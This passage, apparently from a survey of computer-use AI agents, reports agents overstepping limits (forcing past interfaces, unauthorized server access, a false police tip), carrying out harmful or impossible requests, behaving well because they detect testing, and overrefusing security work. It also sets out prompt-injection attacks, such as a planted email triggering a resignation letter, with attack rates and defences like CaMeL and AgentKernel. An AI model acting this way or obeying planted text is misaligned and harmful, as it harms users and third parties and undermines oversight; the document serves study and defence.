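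When the main agent declares the task finished, another agent checks the saved result. This checker gets the user's request and access to the machine, but not the main agent's account of its work. If it finds a problem, the main agent gets up to three chances to fix it. In one run, the checker found that only 8 of 14 events were in the calendar, although a separate file listed all of them.

Yang and colleagues tested StateAct on OSWorld 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.8 as its model:

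| Version | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| XLANG Lab's harness | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct without the final checker | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| StateAct with the main agent controlling the screen | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Commands only, without helpers or checker | 15.7% | 45.9% |

StateAct cost about $7.80 per task, roughly a ninth of the cost with XLANG Lab's harness. It used the GUI agent in only 28 of the 108 tasks. The comparison with the commands-only version suggests that the helpers and checks are essential, but it doesn't isolate the GUI agent's contribution. On the shorter OSWorld-Verified tasks, StateAct had almost no advantage, scoring 78.4% against 77.3%.

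Reading the data directly did not prevent wrong decisions. Of the 79 tasks that StateAct failed to complete, 38 failed mainly because the agent misread an instruction or calculated a wrong value. The checker also approved 68 of the 76 incomplete results it inspected. It could detect a missing file, but when a request or source was easy to misinterpret, it tended to make the same mistake as the main agent.

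### CLI-Anything: commands for graphical programs

During the task, StateAct has to discover how each application stores its data. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes doing this work once and giving the application a command-line interface (CLI), a set of typed commands that any agent can use.

The builder first finds the code behind the program's buttons, then writes commands that control it. Each command returns structured text, and the agent can inspect the project or undo a change. The original program still produces the final file. Tests open that file to check it, because a command can finish without an error and still produce nothing useful.

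Blender, a program for 3D modeling, already has a scripting interface. In CLI-Anything's command-line interface for Blender, a command such as `object add cube` changes a text description of the scene. A converter turns this description into a Python script, which Blender runs in the background to render the picture. The command-line interface has 53 public commands for objects, materials, lights, cameras and similar features.

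The card game Slay the Spire II had no comparable interface, so the researchers added a small program that runs inside the game. The program reads the current hand, enemies and menus, and accepts 24 kinds of action. An agent can play a card with one command instead of dragging it across a moving screen.

The project's catalogue lists 65 of these interfaces and 18 from other developers. These counts show that the method works for many kinds of software, but they don't measure how much more often agents complete their tasks with it.

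### What code can't reach

Much software is impractical to control with code. Its data may be on a company's server, in an undocumented format or accessible only through a screen that scripts can't control. Yang, Fan and Huang accept that such programs may still require the GUI. Adding a program inside a running application, as they did with the game, takes considerable work and isn't always possible.

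Some tasks, such as editing a photo or arranging a slide, require the agent to look at the result. An agent that works directly on the data can also miss a requirement that is obvious in the application. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a tutorial showed how to build an animated slide from editable objects. GPT-5.5 recognized the effects but produced a series of finished pictures, so the user couldn't have edited the slide as the tutorial intended.

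The best evidence therefore supports using both code and clicking. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) instructs its agent to use code when the result belongs in a file and the GUI when it has to be in an open application. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) finds that code can be more reliable than clicking on long office tasks, but warns against concluding that coding agents can replace computer-use agents in general.

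Developers now also train models to switch between clicking and code. In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), typed commands made up 40.7% of the model's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on the longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

HCU offers models a third option, control through the accessibility tree. In one call, an agent can select a checkbox by its identifier, wait until the tree lists it as checked, and continue. Before each action, HCU confirms that the target still exists or that the windows haven't moved since the last screenshot.

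Wang and colleagues removed these options one at a time on the original OSWorld, using GPT-5.4. Without the accessibility tools, the score fell from 65.59% to 62.79%. Without screenshots and mouse control, it was 66.08%, a difference within normal variation, but the agent needed 12% more steps. The accessibility tree still described what was on the screen in that run, so the result doesn't mean that code alone was enough.

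The choice of interface seems to matter less for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested. On OSWorld 2.0, it completed 32.40% of the tasks with HCU and 31.50% with another interface that offered the same three kinds of access, a difference of about one task.

### Is computer use largely solved?

The evidence that it is comes from short tasks. Yutori lists a top score of 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, well above the students' score on the original test. Grounding has also improved greatly, and the failures on OSWorld 2.0 usually had other causes. This is strong evidence for routine operations on a familiar desktop.

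XLANG Lab argues that such scores overstate progress because real work involves longer and more connected tasks. Even with newer models, agents finished only about a third of the full OSWorld 2.0 task set. The models tested in June still had difficulty with precise drawing and moving targets.

The high partial scores of late 2026 don't show how many tasks the agents finished. Partial progress can be useful if a person reviews the work before it takes effect. In the expense task, however, the agent had already submitted the claim, so the user would have to find and correct the errors afterwards.

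## Harmful actions without an outside attack: mistakes, overreach and harmful requests

In OSWorld 2.0, an agent filing conference expenses entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and then submitted the claim. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's wrong action has already changed something, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Agents also often work in the user's accounts, so a bank or file server treats their actions as the user's. The harm can fall on people who never agreed to deal with an agent, such as a stranger who receives a private document because the agent guessed an email address.

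None of this requires an attacker. Without one, harm can still arise in three ways:

- The agent causes a careless side effect. Asked to publish a project's code, it also publishes a password that someone left in the files.
- The agent goes beyond what the user or a system's owner has authorized. Asked to look up a figure, it gets into a database that requires payment.
- The user asks for something harmful, such as a threatening message to a colleague, and the agent sends it.

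A more capable agent should have fewer accidents, but it could also deliver the threat more reliably.

### Imitation tools and model judges

ToolEmu, a test environment from 2023, uses a language model to imitate software tools, so researchers can safely find out whether an agent will send money to the wrong person without using a real bank. When the agent calls a transfer function, this model writes a plausible reply, such as a confirmation with a new balance. Another model then reviews the record for risky actions. Researchers can test, with little effort, requests that leave out something important, such as "pay my share of the rent" with no amount. But ToolEmu works entirely in text, so it can't reveal mistakes that come from misreading a screen. The imitation might also accept a transfer that a real bank would reject.

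OS-Harm (2025) uses OSWorld's virtual desktops to test agents for harmful requests, prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. A language model judges each run because OSWorld's scripts can miss unexpected damage. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) adopted this method in *Just Do It!?*, but they object that OS-Harm treats unrequested harm only as an occasional mistake caused by limited ability or faulty reasoning. They argue that agents have a more general tendency, which they call blind goal-directedness, to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

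### Blind goal-directedness

The BLIND-ACT benchmark has 90 tasks on OSWorld's desktops, 30 for each of three situations. In the first, a harmless request becomes harmful in context. For example, the agent is asked to copy the text of a file into a comment on someone's post, and the text is a death threat.

In the second, the request is ambiguous. A user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files.

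The third group consists of contradictory or impossible requests, such as one to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk. After failing in the graphical interface, agents tried typed commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start.

OpenAI's o4-mini judged each run from the agent's reasoning, its actions and the accessibility tree at every step, with a note on what to look for in that task. It decided whether the agent intended the undesirable action and whether it carried the action out. The table shows the share of tasks, in percent:

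| Model | Intended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8 | 17.7 |
| o4-mini | 86.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4 | 21.1 |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 73.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3 | 38.9 |
| Average | 80.8 | 41.3 |

The two small models, Llama and Qwen, did the least damage because they often failed at what they attempted. Llama carried out about a fifth of the undesirable actions it intended, and Claude Opus 4 about three fifths. A low figure in the last column can therefore reflect limited ability rather than caution.

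Shayegani and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this behavior and refined them in pilot runs until they did so reliably, so the 80.8% average is not an estimate of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much caution would hinder normal work.

Three of the researchers labeled 48 runs by hand, and the judge agreed with them 93.75% of the time. It flagged every run in which they saw a blind intention, but about 9% of the runs it flagged were false positives, so the rates may be slightly too high. All 48 runs came from GPT-4.1, so the judge's accuracy on the other models is uncertain.

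In some tasks, it is also unclear how far an agent should obey. In one, a user tells the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. Following the instruction would expose the files, but quietly choosing a stricter setting would disobey an explicit order. The safest response is probably to stop and ask the user.

With an added prompt to consider safety, o4-mini wrote that full access was insecure and named a safer setting, but then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the huge partition was unsafe and unrealistic but that it should proceed because the user had requested it, and it did. Getting a model to think about risks therefore isn't enough by itself to prevent harmful actions.

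Prompts helped on average. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to consider safety, privacy and feasibility and to reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate of blind intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. Most other models improved less, and Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse.

### A leaked key and a full disk

*OSWorld 2.0* adds eight checks for side effects to some of its tasks, separate from the completion score. For example, they test whether the agent exposed fake passwords or keys, damaged the user's documents, filled the disk, left unsafe programs running or gave an account wider permissions.

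In one task, an agent had to push a project to the code-hosting site GitLab. It did, but it also published a secret key for an online service that was in one of the project's files. In another, an agent working on an audio mix saw that the disk had only about 398 megabytes free. It downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which could have crashed the system. These cases show that capable agents make such mistakes in realistic work, but not how often.

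XLANG Lab also examined all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for signs that the agents had forced their way past obstacles. The table gives the number of tasks out of 108 for each model:

| Behavior | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted an application's hidden data | 16 | 14 |
| Bypassed the visible interface in any way | 27 | 45 |
| Bypassed it by changing the system environment | 6 | 35 |
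| Bypassed it by forcibly closing programs | 11 | 12 |

The last two rows are subsets of the second row, and one run can count in both. Some of this behavior is plainly risky. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings, which could have destroyed unsaved work. But StateAct is also designed to read data behind the screen. Whether reading hidden data counts as overreach depends on whether the user would have allowed it, which the table doesn't show.

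### Unintended actions on real websites

All these tests took place in simulations or controlled environments. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described what Claude models had done on real websites. In some cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or reached data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it submitted a sensitive form or got around limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

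Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. The model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, type in personal data or make destructive submissions. It had not ruled out submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions can prevent only the harms its writers foresee, and this task required an agent to act on strangers' websites, so the test's design was partly at fault.

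The police marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. They still objected that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They also criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The tip had little impact partly because the police filtered it out, since Anthropic had not stopped the submission or noticed it promptly.

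*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations. The restriction will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Until then, its tests cannot include the live web, where many of its customers' agents work.

More serious overreach occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of an exercise by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models, so the rate doesn't apply to office work.

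### From 48% to zero

OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorized target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. According to the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which the model has to retrieve a piece of data called a "flag", and placed a second, forbidden flag in the software surrounding the exercise. A model could then take the forbidden flag when it failed to reach the real one.

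The 48% result is strong evidence that Sol often overstepped when the permitted route was very hard and a forbidden one was available. The zero is harder to interpret. If a model fails none of n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about

3 / n

or 3% for 100 cases. The bound applies only to situations like those in the test, and an agent may face different temptations in an inbox or a payroll system.

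A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were weak evidence either way because it was aware of being tested, according to the newsletter Transformer. The forum post raises the same doubt about OpenAI's test.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a smaller difference in a broader comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This suggests that Astra is an improvement and that its score of zero isn't its general failure rate, although a flag doesn't prove misbehavior.

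### Harmful requests

A model can refuse an openly harmful request before it does anything, but refusal is harder when the harm appears partway through the task. Shayegani and colleagues write that an agent would refuse to post a death threat written in the user's instruction. When the threat was in a file, agents opened the file, copied the text and posted it. Each of these steps is ordinary, so a filter that checks only the user's request would miss the harm. Shayegani and colleagues recommend monitoring the content of the whole run.

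In some runs, agents focused on how to operate the software and ignored what they were using it for. One agent researching how to make explosives reasoned about whether to use mouse clicks or keyboard shortcuts. It can also be hard to distinguish a harmful request from a harmful shortcut. When a user asked an agent to minimize their taxes, it assumed that the user was a citizen and had a disability, and so made false statements the user had not asked for.

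OpenAI reports that Astra acts more safely than Sol when a user asks for help planning a violent attack or committing fraud, but its overview gives no rates. Stricter refusals can also block legitimate work. At launch, Astra reviewed and patched code but refused to write working demonstrations of security flaws, although defenders also use such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI plans to relax this restriction through a separate access program.

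### Confirmations, permissions, sandboxes and undo

A harness can ask the user to confirm consequential steps, such as sending, paying or deleting, but it first has to detect them. AutoDroid missed some risky actions and gave some false alarms. Asking more often would catch more risky actions but interrupt the user more.

People often don't read such requests. For the 2012 study *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to permissions during installation, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. This is indirect evidence about agents, because users may pay more attention to a question about one particular payment than to a standard list. But an agent that takes hundreds of actions could also ask far more questions. In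 the expense task, a final confirmation would have helped only if the user had checked the location entered for the allowance.

OpenAI's coding product Codex also has an automatic reviewer that can deny an agent's action. OpenAI tested it on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. The reviewer cut Sol's rate of unsafe outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. Astra's remaining failures may be harder for a reviewer to recognize, but differences this small could also be due to chance. OpenAI warns that its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

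Narrow permissions can prevent harm even when nobody is watching the agent. An agent that only needs to find receipts can be allowed to read the inbox but not to send mail. A harness that blocked all form submissions would have stopped the false police tip, regardless of what the instructions left out. But useful tasks often need broad access. The expense claim required access to email, bank records and the expense system, and the agent had to submit a form at the end. Someone also has to choose the permissions for each task, and an agent whose permissions are too narrow will get stuck.

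A sandbox is an isolated environment for the agent, such as OSWorld's virtual machine, and it protects outside systems only if people configure it correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. We can't work out from this how often Claude overreaches, because many of the transcripts may come from runs without internet access.

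Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in the evaluations the company reviewed, models never broke through the boundary of its own sandbox software. They did use configuration mistakes, but without compromising outside systems. Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Isolation also limits what an agent can do, since a completely isolated one can't answer the user's email or book a flight.

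The harness can limit the damage afterward by undoing the agent's changes. If it saves a snapshot before the agent starts, it can restore the files that the wrong script deleted, but snapshots take up space and restoring one also discards any good work done since. Restoring a snapshot can't reverse effects on other people's systems. Once someone has copied a leaked key, deleting it from the repository doesn't help, and the owner has to cancel it and issue a new one. Similarly, resetting the machine that ran Claude's web test would not have withdrawn the tip sent to the Philadelphia police.

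## Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An agent can also do harm by following instructions that an outsider has written into what it reads. This attack is called prompt injection, a term the programmer Simon Willison coined in 2022, according to VentureBeat. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive through a web page, an email or a file instead of the user's own message.

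OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's own testing. An attacker sends a user an email that tells the user's browser agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, sends the resignation and never drafts the reply.

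### Why the model can't reliably tell whose words are orders

A conventional program keeps commands and data apart, so an email program can display a message that says "delete everything" without deleting anything. A language model instead receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the text of a web page as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*).

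Harnesses mark which text comes from the user and which comes from tools, and developers train models to give the two different weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the model treats the marked text differently only because of its training. Training can make the model unlikely to follow a planted instruction, but it can't rule this out. The agent's next action depends on both the user's goal and the observation, so an attacker who writes part of the observation can influence the action without changing the goal.

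### When a planted instruction does damage

Willison lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can access private information, read content that outsiders can write, and send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For example, an agent that only summarizes public web pages has nothing private to leak, and outsiders cannot plant instructions for an agent that reads only the user's own notes.

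Other kinds of damage require less access. The resignation letter revealed no secrets, and it went to the chief executive, not the attacker. The agent only had to read an email from an outsider and be able to send email.

OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, check its confirmation requests and give it specific tasks rather than broad ones such as handling all their email. These steps reduce the possible damage but depend on the user's judgment. According to VentureBeat, Willison objects that it is unfair to expect non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions.

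### From demonstrations to rates

In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing chat assistant act against its user, for example by trying to obtain personal details. The demonstrations established that the attack was possible, but not how often it worked.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often agents follow planted instructions. It has 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat tools, and 629 test cases that combine a user's task with an attacker's goal. A program checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when nobody attacked them, and attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a detector for planted instructions cut the attack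 success rate to 8%. As on BLIND-ACT, a low attack success rate can partly reflect an agent's limited ability.

By 2026, Claude models scored so well on most public tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. The security company Gray Swan therefore collected new attacks through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, describe one of these competitions. Gray Swan then built a benchmark from attacks that had worked against several models. The attacks' goals include stealing private data, destroying files and making payments.

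Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports results on 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, uses 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Version of the test | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
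| July, 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July, 28 scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| September, 37 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September, 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| September, 37 scenarios | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, although the model was the same. The two figures can't be compared directly because Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks to the test, and Anthropic had begun to run it with filters that pass some requests to an older model. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools.

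In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable to attacks hidden in material that a tool returned than to direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the hidden attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on browser use in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded when "auto mode" was on. This mode adds two safeguards: a probe that checks incoming material for planted instructions, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attack worked in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded with the safeguards on. Zero failures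 in 129 independent scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

### What a patient attacker can do

A benchmark stops after a fixed number of attempts, but an attacker doesn't have to. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate rose with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula predicts about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The difference is probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

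An attacker can also send one email to many people. At Opus 5's July rate of 0.2% per attempt, a message that reached 1,000 similar agents would hijack about two of them on average.

The benchmark's attacks are also fixed in advance, whereas a patient attacker can study the failures and improve. Anthropic's September card reports a test of this kind of attacker, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5, 90.93% of attempts succeeded without the probe and 18.21% with it. In both cases, the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario. These results are compatible with the zero in the browser test, which used different tasks, far fewer attempts and an additional safeguard. But they show that a low success rate for known attacks is little evidence of safety against an attacker who can practise on the target.

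Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. These are fair reasons not to read 90.93% as a forecast, but they apply less to widely used products, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise in private.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Later results fit this view, since attacks became much less likely to succeed but no test showed that a determined attacker would always fail.

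### Training the model and filtering its input

One defence is to train the model to resist planted instructions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker writes an instruction, tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, and revises it several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked. OpenAI reports that a later version of the attacker, GPT-Red, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

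Training an agent on attacks doesn't change what it can do, and this defence has brought large gains. But it protects best against attacks that resemble those in training. In November, Zorz (2026) reported on a study in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). A large collection may mostly repeat one attack, so the number of attacks found is a poor measure of how wide a range the training covers.

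Filters outside the model can catch some of what training misses. In a browser test that allowed 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic found that its original safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic still describes a rate of 1% as a meaningful risk.

A filter against one danger can also make an agent easier to hijack. Anthropic's filter for hacking content passes suspicious requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

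### Writing the program before reading the data

Another defence limits what planted text can affect, whether or not the model treats it as genuine. Suppose the agent in the out-of-office task has to find the user's travel dates in the inbox. In a ReAct loop, the agent searches the inbox, and the harness adds the emails it finds, including the attacker's, to the context. The model then chooses its next action based on everything in that context. Its action space includes sending email, so the planted text can make the model send the resignation letter next.

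A system can instead write the whole program from the user's request alone, as ViperGPT did for questions about images:

```
booking = find_email("flight booking")
dates = extract_dates(booking)
save_draft("I am away " + dates)
```

The function `extract_dates` calls a second model, which reads the email but has no tools and can return only dates. The attacker's email may cause this model to return wrong dates, but the program contains no command that sends anything, and nothing in the inbox can add one.

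*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, and the other reads the untrusted material. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and checks the values against a policy before every tool call.

CaMeL needs the record because a fixed program protects the steps but not the values that pass through them. An attacker could send a false booking confirmation that would put the wrong dates in the draft. If the second model could return any text, the attacker could choose what the draft says. The risk is greater if the program takes an address from an email and sends a document there, since the attacker might supply the address. CaMeL can detect that the address came from an untrusted source and stop or ask the user, but it can't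 tell whether a date is true.

This protection makes agents less flexible. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. People also have to write policies and answer the questions that the policies raise.

Some requests don't fit the method. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a list that a manager emailed, the agent can't plan the steps before reading the email. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 posed the same problem because it changed partway through. Operating a screen is also hard to plan in advance, because an unexpected dialog can require a new step.

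### Enforcement by the operating system

A third approach moves the checks into the operating system, where the agent can't switch them off. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies Android so that agents don't see private data by default. The system replaces a home address, for instance, with a placeholder that shows only the type of information. To fill in a delivery form, the agent asks a trusted part of the system to enter the real address. That part first checks the policy and, if necessary, asks the user.

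AOHP also attaches a label to each private value. The label stays with the value when the agent copies it or combines it with other text, and the system checks the label before anything leaves the phone. A planted instruction to send the user's address to a stranger would therefore fail because the agent doesn't have the address, and the system can also block the transfer.

The resignation letter is harder to stop because it needn't contain any private data, so a check for private data could let it through. The system would need a separate rule, such as requiring approval for every email to a new recipient or on a sensitive subject, and adding rules would interrupt the user more often.

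Zhao and colleagues report that the same agent completed 75.56% of the work on AOHP and 54.44% on ordinary Android, over 30 tasks that they wrote themselves. This shows that protection need not make an agent less useful, but it doesn't isolate the protection's effect on performance. AOHP also gave the agent typed commands, structured screen descriptions and other shortcuts, which probably account for the improvement. They support their security claims with case studies and don't measure how often attacks succeed. Phone makers would also have to adopt the modified system.

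Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentKernel* why existing operating systems can't stop prompt injection. An operating system checks requests to open files or use the network, but a planted instruction in a tool's reply is ordinary, well-formed text that breaks none of its rules. If the hijacked agent then writes to a file it has permission to change, the write also looks legitimate.

In one scenario, an attacker leaves a comment on a proposed code change. A reviewing agent reads the comment and stores a misleading summary in its memory. Later, another agent relies on the summary and releases malicious code. Blocking one suspicious action may come too late, because the harmful text is already in the agents' own records.

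Many current safety tools run inside the agent's own process, where a compromised agent may be able to bypass them. AgentKernel places a mandatory layer between agents and everything they read, remember or do. It labels outside content before the model receives it, keeps the label when an agent stores the content, and checks each action against the agent's permissions, including requests that reach the operating system.

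The design addresses attacks that unfold over several steps, but Zou and colleagues support it with a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, so how often it would stop real attacks is unknown. It also depends on good policies, because if the rules let an agent email anyone, a hijacked agent can do so too, even with compulsory enforcement.

The three defences can be used together. Training and filters work with almost any task but can fail against a new attack. A fixed program gives a guarantee about the agent's steps, but only for tasks that can be planned in advance. Operating-system checks can protect agents that need to adapt as they work, if somebody has specified what those agents may do with each kind of data.

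### Ordinary persuasion

A web page can also influence an agent without giving it instructions. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested two common techniques for doing this in a simulated online grocery store. They ran 3,600 agents on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent had to buy six products for a meal with friends, choosing between two options for each.

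For some agents, the store had already selected one of the two products. For others, it described one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. A control group saw neither. Halimeh and colleagues varied which product the store promoted, so agents that ignored the promotion would choose it half the time. The table shows how often they did choose it:

| Page design | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
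|---|---|---|
| No promotion | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to accept the preselected product, mainly among the companies' larger models. It also made agents slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction claim, mainly among the smaller models.

These agents had little reason to resist, because the user had asked only for the "preferred product" and hadn't mentioned price or quality. High customer satisfaction, if the claim is true, is a sensible reason to choose a product. The experiment shows that a seller can decide most purchases when the user leaves the choice open, but not that a page could make an agent ignore a user's stated budget.

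Defences against prompt injection would do little to stop a product page from influencing an agent's choice without planted instructions. A filter that looks for such instructions would find none, and the user has authorized the agent to make a purchase. A fixed program could require the agent to compare prices, but if the program asks a model to pick the better product from the page, the page can still affect the answer.
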